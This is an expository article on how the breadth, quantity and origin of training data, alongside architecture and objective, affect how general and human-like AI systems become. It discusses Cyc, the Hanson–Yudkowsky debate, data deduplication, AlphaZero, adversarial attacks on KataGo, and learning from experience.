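# Whether breadth of training data determines how general and human-like an AI system becomes

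## What shapes a trained AI system: data, architecture and objective

Most AI systems now in wide use are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some do one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Others, especially the large language models behind chatbots, can translate, write software and answer questions about tax law. Language models also learn mostly from text that people wrote, and they often sound like people. People therefore tend to make two claims together, that broad training data make a system general and that human data make it human-like, but either could be true without the other. A trained system's abilities also depend on the structure of its network and the goal of its training, as well as on its data.

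### How training works

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. The steps use adjustable numbers, the weights, of which a large model has many billions. At the start the weights are random, and so the output is useless. Training then repeats one cycle a great many times. An example goes in, the network produces an output, and a formula scores that output. Software works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would make the score better or worse, and how steeply. Every weight then moves a little in the better direction. For a single weight *w* and an error *L* that training should push down, the step is

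*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where the derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* gives the steepness and *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The architecture is the network's structure, including how many layers it has and how its parts connect, which stays fixed while training changes the weights. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small filters to every patch of a picture. A transformer, the usual design for language models, can use the preceding words when it processes each word. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. The training data are everything the system learns from, including text, images, recorded actions and any experience the system generates by acting in an environment.

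The objective in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, is to predict text. The network takes in a passage and gives a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. For example, if "mat" follows "the cat sat on the" and the network gave it a probability of 0.20, the error is about 1.61. If the next adjustment raises that probability to 0.25, the error falls to about 1.39.

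In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward based on the outcome, such as whether it wins a game or writes a program that passes its tests. It does not need a correct answer to copy. Researchers call it self-play when the system's opponent in a game is a copy of itself. Chatbot developers usually pretrain a model first and then apply reinforcement learning, so a chatbot has typically been trained on more than one objective.

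The goal of training is generalisation, meaning good performance on cases that were not in the training data, but the data can leave open how a network will generalise. Suppose a network learns to sort pictures from training data that contain only red circles, labelled "yes", and blue squares, labelled "no". After it has learned to label all of these correctly, it is shown a red square. It will answer "yes" if it has learned a rule about colour and "no" if it has learned a rule about shape. Both rules fit every training example, so which one it learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. The bias may come from the architecture, the objective (for example, a penalty on large weights) or details of the training procedure.

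The breadth of training data is the number of different kinds of task, domain and situation they contain, as distinct from the amount of data. If a network is trained to tell red circles from blue squares, the data don't determine whether it should sort by colour or by shape. A million more red circles and blue squares wouldn't resolve this, but a few labelled red squares would. Broader data therefore leave fewer decisions to the network's inductive bias, though they never remove them all. The same network would still have to rely on that bias to classify a green triangle.

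### Generality, likeness to people, and a fair test

General ability is the range of tasks a system handles well, including unfamiliar ones, while human-likeness is how closely its behaviour, errors or internal representations resemble those of people. Both take some work to measure, but a system could clearly have one without the other. A program that learned only to predict the next move of an average club chess player might reproduce that player's blunders faithfully and be able to do nothing else. A system that learned hundreds of trades by trial and error in simulation might be very broad and still make mistakes that no person would make.

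To find out what makes a system general or human-like, researchers have to change one factor and hold the others fixed. They can test the breadth of data by training two copies of the same network with the same objective, one on a narrow collection and one on a wide one. The two collections should be equally large and the two runs should use the same amount of computation, because otherwise the broader data may produce better results only because there is more of it. They can test architecture by training two different networks on the same examples with the same objective. The factors may also interact. For example, a large network may benefit from variety that a small one lacks the capacity to learn from, in which case results from the small network won't apply to the large one.

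Everyday comparisons rarely come near this standard. People often set a chess engine beside a chatbot and conclude that the chatbot is the more general of the two because it learned from so much more of the world. Take an engine of the self-taught kind, such as AlphaZero from the company DeepMind:

| | Self-taught chess engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Games against itself | Mostly text by people, then scored attempts at tasks |
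| **Architecture** | A network that rates moves and positions, joined to a search through possible continuations | One large transformer that produces text piece by piece |
| **Objective** | Win the game | Predict the next word, then earn reward for good answers |

The two systems differ in every row, so comparing them cannot show whether the chatbot's range comes from its training data, the transformer architecture or the objective of next-word prediction. The comparison also cannot show whether the chatbot resembles people because people wrote its data or because predicting what people write rewards resemblance.

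### Lenat and Feigenbaum's case for breadth

The argument for breadth is older than language models, and some of its strongest advocates planned to enter the knowledge by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a conference paper that they expanded in 1991, started from the success of expert systems, which did one professional job by applying if/then rules that engineers had drawn out of human specialists. The reasoning parts of these programs were simple, so Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that the power lay in the rules. Their Knowledge Principle states that a system performs a complex task well primarily because of the specific knowledge it has about that domain. They also conjectured that intelligence needs no sophisticated method of control that the field had yet to discover, which in present terms puts content ahead of architecture.

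Their neatest evidence came from Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum helped to build and that works out the structure of a molecule. For a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, Lenat and Feigenbaum reported, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut these to 14,715,814, rules of thumb about mass spectra to 1,284,792, and chemical first principles to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then left one. This comes fairly close to changing one factor at a time, since the problem stayed put while the knowledge grew, and the specific knowledge did far more than the general. (The last step also brought in a new kind of measurement, so knowledge does not deserve all the credit.)

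The argument for breadth starts from the brittleness of expert systems, which did well within the limits of their knowledge but failed absurdly beyond them. In one example, a program for diagnosing skin disease might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. People fail more gradually. According to the Breadth Hypothesis, this is because intelligent performance in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge, or drawing an analogy to specific knowledge from a distant field. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general knowledge of electronics, then look for a "leak" as if the current were water, then turn the device off and on, and finally hit it.

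Analogy can make even a specific fact general, because the fact can then help with problems in other fields. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described a doctor who has run out of medical ideas and starts to treat the disease as an enemy in a war, to be contained or probed. Facts about warfare are as specific as facts about medicine, but they give the doctor more options to try. On this view, a system needs many specific facts from seemingly irrelevant fields as well as abstract principles.

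Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that the evidence for breadth was thinner than the evidence for specific knowledge, so they called their claim about breadth a hypothesis and not a principle. Most of their evidence was programs that failed because they lacked common sense. These failures make it plausible that narrowness does harm, but they do not establish that adding breadth would fix the problem, or how much breadth would be enough.

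### Cyc

Lenat tried to find out with Cyc, a project he had started in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes the method as writing down knowledge about the world as statements of logic and having a computer combine them to draw conclusions. Lenat's team worked through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, encoding the stated facts but mainly what the writer had taken for granted, such as that ore must be worth less than the metal people make from it.

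The plan had three stages. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program knew enough to acquire more by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would do its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that under a million frames (structured entries, roughly one for each concept) would improve performance significantly, and that this would take about two person-centuries of work, 50 million dollars and a decade. They did not think a machine could simply learn from the beginning. Lenat's earlier programs AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and rules on their own, had stalled, and he blamed the small stock of knowledge they started from, because a learner that knows little learns slowly. Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of the field's vain hopes.

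They also saw little value in controlled comparisons. They regarded varying one variable to run respectable statistical tests as one of psychology's evasions. They preferred to build a large system and see what surprised them.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, objected in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) to the whole conception of knowledge as explicit statements that one can store in bulk and consult later. He argued that a statement's meaning depends on its context and on its use by someone engaged with the things it is about. If he is right, a machine could hold every sentence in the encyclopedia, along with everything the sentences presuppose, and still not know what its readers know. Adding more entries would not supply the engagement it lacks.

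The forecast proved too optimistic. Liu's *Cyc*, an essay presented as an obituary, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, with no evidence of general intelligence. That is ten times the labour and four times the money estimated in 1987. Lenat repeatedly predicted that the system would soon start learning in earnest from reading, but according to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), this never happened. Cyc did have practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies, in which the system was to give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice. But developers had to add new medical knowledge and a new interface for this job, which seems much like building an expert system.

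Cyc combined a very large and broad store of explicit statements with a program for drawing inferences, but it did not develop general ability. This counts against the Breadth Hypothesis as Lenat pursued it, but it is much weaker evidence about breadth in a trained network. Human editors chose Cyc's facts and the form in which the program held them, and Cyc had no weights for an objective to adjust across millions of examples. There was also no equally large but narrower system to compare it with, so nobody can tell what breadth contributed even among hand-coded systems. Later language models don't simply support Lenat's position either, because they gained the breadth he wanted by a method he had ruled out.

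### Content against architecture

In 2008, economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed Cyc while arguing on a shared blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. The answer depended largely on where ability comes from. One machine might pull ahead that quickly if ability comes from a few deep insights into how to build a mind, but not if it comes from an enormous stock of accumulated detail, which would take too long to collect.

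In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson (2008) defended Lenat's conclusion that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake, and he proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play exactly as before, while Cyc would keep perhaps a little counting and some simple logic. Hanson answered that the same treatment would wreck a person's conversation too, so the test was a poor way to detect real knowledge. Hanson seems right about the test, but Yudkowsky's underlying complaint does not depend on it. That complaint, that symbols tied only to other symbols are not about anything, is close to Smith's.

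Yudkowsky and Hanson's better argument was about chimpanzees. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees share most of our DNA and much of our brain's gross structure, yet a chimpanzee can be trained to hold up signs for "Paris", "is-capital-of" and "France" without ever understanding the fact. A human can learn it from the same lesson, which looks like a difference in architecture. In his fullest answer, in 2011, Hanson argued that the human advantage was the accumulation of insights through culture, which brings little benefit until it passes a threshold that language and free hands helped our ancestors cross. It is hard to judge between the two explanations because humans and chimpanzees differ in both brain and upbringing, and giving them the same short lesson doesn't equalize what they learned growing up.

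Hanson's and Yudkowsky's terms do not correspond neatly to data, architecture and objective. Hanson uses "content" for knowledge wherever it is held, including in economic habits and institutions. Yudkowsky's "architecture" includes the ability to look for causes in one's surroundings, which in a trained system might come from any of the three factors. They rarely mention the objective by name, and that omission matters for the evidence each side later claimed.

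Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, cited DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as support for his view. The program used no human games, passed human level after three days of self-play and became the strongest version yet, with a simpler design than its predecessors. It did not need the centuries of Go knowledge that humans had built up. Yudkowsky granted that it was clearly not a general AI. He gave less attention to the fact that Go comes with a perfect objective: the rules determine who won, and a program can play as many games as its hardware allows. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learned from an immense quantity of data, which it generated itself. Hanson, responding to Yudkowsky's claims about Go in *How Different AGI Software*, argued that single large advances do happen but are rare, and that most innovation comes as many small gains.

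Both sides could later claim some support from language models. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a retrospective that scores the debate prediction by prediction, sides firmly with Yudkowsky on Cyc. On human content it leans towards Hanson, with reservations, because developers had trained GPT-4, the most general system at the time, on a significant fraction of everything people have written. Yudkowsky had cited the earlier GPT-3 as a success for his own view because one fairly simple architecture had generalised across so many subjects. The reviewer could not find a clear prediction of this by Yudkowsky, and judged that neither man had been definite enough on the point to claim victory.

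A GPT model's generality and human-likeness could come from its wide human data or from its simple general-purpose architecture, because it has both. Comparing it with AlphaGo Zero does not separate these explanations, because the two systems differ in both data and architecture, as a chess engine and a chatbot do. Testing them separately requires training the same network on less varied text, or a different network on the same text.

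## Narrow and broad training data

The breadth of training data is distinct from its quantity, its quality (how accurate and well made it is) and its origin (whether people or machines produced it). The web text used to train language models is enormous, varied and mostly written by people, so it is easy to credit one of these properties with another's effect.

### One sentence, 61,036 times

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four standard collections of English text for repetition. One of them, C4, holds about 360 million web documents, and its training portion repeats a single 61-word sentence, apparently sales copy for wedding decorations, 61,036 times. Together, the copies contain about 3.7 million words. Lampinen, in *Rich data drive generalization*, compares a total of roughly this size to almost a year of a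 child's experience. Unlike the repeated text, a year of a child's experience includes a great many different sentences.

Most repetition on the web is less blatant. One page in C4 advertises flights from Halifax to Basel, and another uses nearly the same words to advertise flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Lee and colleagues counted two documents as near-duplicates if their edit similarity was above 0.8. They calculated this score by counting the changes needed to turn one text into the other, dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. Two 60-word advertisements that differ in six words score 1 − 6/60 = 0.9. Near-duplicates made up about 3% of C4 and almost 14% of RealNews, a collection of news articles, partly because many news sites publish the same agency story.

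Removing copies reduces the quantity of text but very little of its variety, so it is a fairly clean way to separate the two. Lee and colleagues trained three language models with the same architecture and objective, one on the original C4 and two on versions without the duplicates. Each model went through its own collection about twice, so the models with cleaned data trained on fewer words. They still predicted new text as well as the original model or better overall. On English Wikipedia, removing exact repeats lowered the larger model's perplexity by almost 3 points. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the average prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.) After one pass through the data, long passages copied verbatim from the training data made up 1.9% of the original model's output, but under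 0.2% of the output of the models with cleaned data. The original model kept an advantage only on test passages with near-copies in its training data, which suggests that the extra words had mostly taught it those passages.

Going over a varied collection many times can still help a model learn what is in it. In one experiment in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models with 146 million weights, trained on only 100 million distinct tokens (words or fragments of words), did best after 59 passes through them. But repetition adds no breadth, and its benefit shrinks until further passes do harm.

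Raising the quality of training data can reduce its breadth. A developer who keeps only encyclopedia articles gets accurate prose with few duplicates, but loses the arguments, jokes, recipes and bad advice that make up much of what people write. Lampinen describes the data for language models as richer and more diverse than those of older linguistic models, but also much noisier. Supposedly human text from the web is also partly machine-made. Lee and colleagues noticed that computer programs produced much of the near-duplicate text in C4 and Wikipedia by filling names and dates into a template.

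### Measuring diversity with entropy

A simple way to put a number on diversity is to sort the data into domains and calculate the entropy of the mixture. If a fraction *pᵢ* of the data belongs to domain *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

It is the average of −ln *p*, the same error that a language model's training reduces, for someone who knows the proportions and has to guess which domain a random document comes from. The guess is hardest when the domains are equally common. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives an effective number of domains, which is easier to read. For a collection with four domains, say law, medicine, cookery and sport:

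| Shares of the four domains | Entropy *H* | Effective number of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.18 |

The last collection nominally covers four domains but is barely more diverse than a collection with one, which a count of domains would not show.

The entropy depends heavily on how the data is divided into domains, though. Splitting "sport" into football, tennis and rowing raises it even though the data stays the same. The formula also treats every pair of domains as equally different, so a mixture of chess and shogi (Japanese chess) scores the same as a mixture of chess and cookery. It doesn't measure variety within a domain, so 61,036 copies of one sentence about weddings count as much as 61,036 different sentences about weddings. And since it uses only proportions, a dataset of four pages can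 score as high as one of four million.

Entropy can also be high when some combinations are missing from the data. Suppose the red circles and blue squares in the earlier example are equally common. Colour and shape then each have the maximum entropy for two options, ln 2, even though red squares and blue circles never appear. Measuring colour and shape jointly would reveal the gap, because the joint entropy would be ln 2, below the maximum of ln 4 for four combinations. But real text varies in too many ways for anyone to list all the combinations in advance.

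These problems make it hard to say how much of a model's success comes from breadth. Larger collections are usually more diverse too, and Lampinen suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to quantity comes from diversity. Lampinen also thinks the field needs better theories of how diversity helps. Until it has them, a measure like entropy is most useful for comparing collections sorted in the same way, and much less useful for comparing the web with a chess database.

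### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from plentiful but extremely narrow data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program received the rules of a game but no human games or advice on how to play. Its network started with random weights and learned only from games the program played against itself.

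For each position, the network produces a probability *p* for every move and a value *v*, its forecast of the result. A search then runs 800 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has not yet tried often. The proportion of simulations that pass through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is normally a better guide than the network's first guess. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then changes the weights θ to reduce

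*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises a wrong forecast. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player then won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The sum moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and *c*‖θ‖² discourages large weights. The updated network then plays the next games, so the training data improve along with the player.

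Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and almost all the same settings for three games:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play games** | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| **Training time** | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| **Layers of input describing a position** | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| **Moves the network can choose from** | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
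| **Result over 100 games** | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on decades of hand-built chess and shogi knowledge. The version of AlphaGo Zero in the match had trained for three days. The method worked for chess even though, as Silver and colleagues pointed out, its network design suited Go better. A convolutional network treats every part of the board alike, which suits Go because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere. Chess has rules that depend on the square, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

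*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, treats AlphaZero as the first program to show that an approach can be both general and strong. This is true of the learning procedure but not of any trained network, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate one for each game. The chess network takes an 8 × 8 board with 119 layers of information as input, so it cannot process a Go position. Someone who wants a program for another game has to write down the rules, design a way to encode the board and train again from random weights.

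The chess network receives only the piece locations over the last eight board states, the player's colour, a move count and a few facts about castling, repetition and progress. In 44 million games, it never had to interpret a sentence, and its only goal was to get the best result, so it has had no practice at teaching a beginner or prolonging a game. Both players see the whole board, so it has never had to infer hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, and it has never had to deal with pieces that slip or break. Its opponent uses the same network and the same way of choosing moves, so it never faces a person with a plan, a weakness or a bad mood.

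These omissions come from the choice of game, not from reinforcement learning itself. Other systems have used it to learn poker and Stratego, which involve hidden information, and to handle a physical Rubik's cube. But each system was trained on its own narrow data, and none of them has all these skills.

Within chess, AlphaZero's training data were less narrow than one might expect from a program playing itself. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had independently discovered the twelve openings people play most often and used them frequently in training. It also beat Stockfish in matches that started from each one. These results suggest, but do not establish, that tens of millions of games will cover everything that matters in a game with fixed rules.

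### The gaps in superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that assumption on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much like AlphaZero. They trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the weights.

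Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used almost no search, and a hard-coded rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. This adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often changes that estimate only one move before the capture.

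This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned its strategy from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. This player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

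One explanation is that self-play almost never produces such rings, so KataGo had too few examples. If so, adding examples should help. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that further training of the adversary produced a slightly different version of the attack. It won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even with 65,536 search steps per move. They also found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This trick won 91% of games against an earlier network with a smaller search.

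Tseng and colleagues then tried a more extensive version of the same remedy. This broader training made attacks require more computation but did not remove the weakness. Over nine rounds, they alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against an adversary. The resulting program beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps per move and 4% when it searched 4,096. The last adversary in the sequence took longer to train and won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

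KataGo's architecture was another possible cause of its weakness to the cyclic attack. KataGo is a convolutional network, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, which then fails on large groups. So Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program entirely on self-play games. It reached roughly the level of top human players but still lost 78% of games to an adapted cyclic attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs against the cyclic attack, and Tseng and colleagues describe this kind of hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. Since changing the architecture did not fix the problem, they name self-play as a likely cause. A program whose only opponent matches it in strength and approach may have little incentive to explore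 strategies that neither side uses.

This is good evidence that a very large quantity of data can leave gaps even in a closed game with simple rules, but weaker evidence that breadth alone would close them. The defended programs trained on many ring-shaped groups and learned to handle those, but small changes in the shape defeated them again, although people find the variants about as easy to deal with. That looks like a failure to learn the general concept as much as a lack of examples. None of these experiments compared self-play with an equal amount of play against a large, varied population of opponents, an alternative that both teams call promising. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, since no one can freeze a human player and practise against the same copy for millions of games.

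### What web text leaves out

Web text supplies much of what AlphaZero would have needed to deal with most of what people deal with. It describes physical objects, hidden motives, conflicting goals and other people in great detail. But it consists mostly of descriptions and finished products. A language model that learns to predict a boiler repair manual doesn't work on a boiler, and its mistakes have no effect on one.

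Seeing the results of its own actions helps a learner because those results depend on the learner's own mistakes. A cook who believes that more yeast always makes better bread will bake a bad loaf and find out. A model with the same false belief can get evidence against it from text only if someone has written about that error. Data from experts can have the same gap, since an expert who never clicks the wrong button doesn't show how to recover from that mistake. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that software agents trained to copy expert demonstrations are limited by what the demonstrations cover and don't interact with the environment while they learn.

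Web text also contains little of the skill that people can't easily put into words. A book can explain how to ride a bicycle, but it doesn't record the rider's constant small corrections. Even for learning language, text is less rich than what a child hears and sees. Lampinen notes that people start with sound, which carries far more information than written words, and that intonation, gesture and shared attention help children learn to speak. Current language models get little or none of this. Recordings and video can fill some of the gap, but a video of a cyclist doesn't include what the cyclist feels through the handlebars.

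Records of long, continuous work are also scarce. A published paper usually leaves out the months of failed attempts, and a contract rarely shows what each side gave up to reach it. The revision histories of software projects are a partial exception, since they record thousands of small changes and some of the reasons for them. For most jobs, though, nobody writes down everything a person saw, tried and decided over a year.

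General intelligence does not necessarily require all of these kinds of data. People who have been blind or deaf from birth have general intelligence despite lacking a great deal of ordinary experience, so different mixtures of data can evidently be enough. Where web text lacks direct examples of a skill, a model trained only on that text would have to infer the skill from indirect evidence, and it may infer some skills quite well.

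### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the missing data should come mainly from AI systems' own activity. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In their account, reinforcement learning mastered many games and simulated tasks but did not get from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of real life. Language models became much more general because human text contains examples of a huge variety of tasks. But they think the field gave up a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, in exchange for this generality.

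Silver and Sutton think there is a limit to what an AI system can learn by imitating people. Developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality text that could improve a strong model, and existing text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. Imitation can also pass on errors. A system trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton argue that an AI system must be able to do the same, or it will keep repeating its sources' beliefs.

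Their proposal has four parts. Systems would learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas most chatbots start afresh with each conversation. The systems would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through conversation. Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. For example, a system that writes cake recipes would be rewarded based on whether people enjoyed the cake, rather than on an expert's judgment of the recipe beforehand. They would also plan using a learned model of their actions' effects, possibly with forms of reasoning quite unlike human language.

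Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that experience can take a system well beyond the examples it starts with. But AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, has the great advantage that a computer can check every result immediately and without error.

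Most work has no such checker. *Echo* (2026), which studies software agents in everyday use, calls this the absence of an automatic oracle. An agent can gather endless records of what it did and what changed, but these don't show whether the change was what the user wanted. Silver and Sutton had already suggested an answer: a network could learn to combine signals from the world, such as costs, exam results and heart rates, to suit each user's goal. If someone wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would correct it over time. The idea is reasonable, but they offer only a sketch, with no experiment. Much depends on the user's corrections, because the measurements can improve while the user is harmed, as when someone takes more steps and injures a knee.

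*Agent Learning via Early Experience* suggests a compromise for cases without a dependable reward. The agent starts with human demonstrations, then tries alternative actions and learns from the unscored results. This would let it find out what happens after a wrong click, for example. It still needs people to provide the demonstrations, and it learns what its actions lead to more directly than it learns which results are good.

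Slow feedback is a further difficulty. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. A tutoring system that learns from exam results might get only a few per student each year. A company with millions of users could collect results in parallel, but it would still have to wait months to learn whether any piece of advice had worked.

A continuous stream of experience can also mislead. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents that did a task, kept a record of it and then faced a similar task after a change had made their experience out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time. Replacing their record with a hand-written one raised success to 58%, or to 88% when the hand-written record included a step to check the stored result, because the agents copied that step. These agents carried experience forward as text in their input, and continued training of the weights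 might work differently. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a system's own experience is naturally better than what people write for it.

KataGo's blind spot is relevant here too, because self-play is experience in Silver and Sutton's sense. KataGo acted, observed the consequences and received a reward set by the rules of the game. It still failed to learn something that amateurs know, probably because its own choices determined which positions it encountered. A learner's experience is only as broad as the situations it gets into, and once it has found a successful routine, it may stop getting into new ones. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a reply to Silver and Sutton on a personal blog, agrees with their direction and adds that static datasets describe the past. That is fair, but new experience can be just as repetitive as an old dataset.

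### Broad data without human examples

DeepMind has tried to build the variety into the environment. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional simulated worlds. Each task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players. The games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and the software can gradually alter the landscape to produce new physical challenges. Because each part can vary separately, a modest set of parts can be combined into a vast number of tasks.

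*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) trained a system called Adaptive Agent in XLand 2.0, a richer version of XLand. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which turn objects into other objects under certain conditions, so an agent may have to experiment to find out which objects to combine. Other tasks require using tools or dividing the work with a partner. The agent gets a reward only when it meets the goal.

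Adaptive Agent is trained to learn quickly rather than to master one task. It gets several trials at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use an early trial to find out what the objects do and apply that knowledge in a later one. Reinforcement learning over a great many tasks adjusts the weights so that the agent gets better at using its memory this way. It can then adapt to a new task through its memory, without any change to the weights. This design tries to avoid the retraining that AlphaZero needed for every new game.

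XLand shows that broad data need not come from human examples, but a generator can vary only what its programmers have made variable. Counting each XLand task as a separate domain would give the collection huge entropy, even though every task takes place in the same kind of simulated space with the same kinds of object. Web text might have far fewer domains on any reasonable list, yet cover subjects as different as divorce law and volcanoes.

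All four combinations of breadth and origin have real examples. Maia, a chess program that learned to predict human players' moves, is an example of narrow human data. The categories are not always distinct. AlphaProof began with human proofs and then made its own, and language models belong with broad human data only because of their pretraining. Silver and Sutton remark that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns everything from experience, and people are part of that experience.

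| Training data | Example | What it learns from | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow, machine-made** | AlphaZero | Millions of games against itself, with a new network for each game | Every other task, and opponents unlike itself |
| **Narrow, human** | Maia | Chess moves that people played | Everything outside chess |
| **Broad, machine-made** | Adaptive Agent | Simulated worlds, games and partners from a generator | Human writing, and anything the generator cannot vary |
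| **Broad, human** | Language models in pretraining | Text on most subjects that people write about | The results of the model's own actions, and skills that people seldom put into words |

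## What it means for a system to be general

An AI system could reasonably be called general in either of two senses. Coverage is the range of tasks it can already do, and adaptability is how quickly it learns a task it can't yet do. A language model has broad coverage because it can answer questions on more subjects than any one person has studied. Adaptive Agent can do nothing outside its simulated worlds, but it is adaptable within them, where it can work out an unfamiliar task in a few trials.

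A system can handle a wide range of tasks and still have almost no ability to learn new ones. Suppose an office uses 1,000 kinds of form. A program has stored templates for 950 of them and fills in any form by copying the closest template. A newly hired clerk knows only 50. Then 20 new kinds of form arrive, each with three completed examples. The program gets all 20 wrong because none of its templates fits. The clerk studies the examples and gets 18 right.

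| | Program | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** existing forms it can fill in | 950 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| **Adaptability:** new forms learned from three examples | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

If the office adds templates for the new forms, the program's coverage rises to 970 of 1,020 forms. Its adaptability stays at zero, so it will fail on the next 20 new forms too.

The claim that broad training data make a system general combines two claims. The first is that broad data increase the range of tasks a system can do, which is close to obvious, since a system that has practised more kinds of task can usually do more of them. The second, that broad data help a system learn tasks unlike any it has practised, is much less obvious.

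### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

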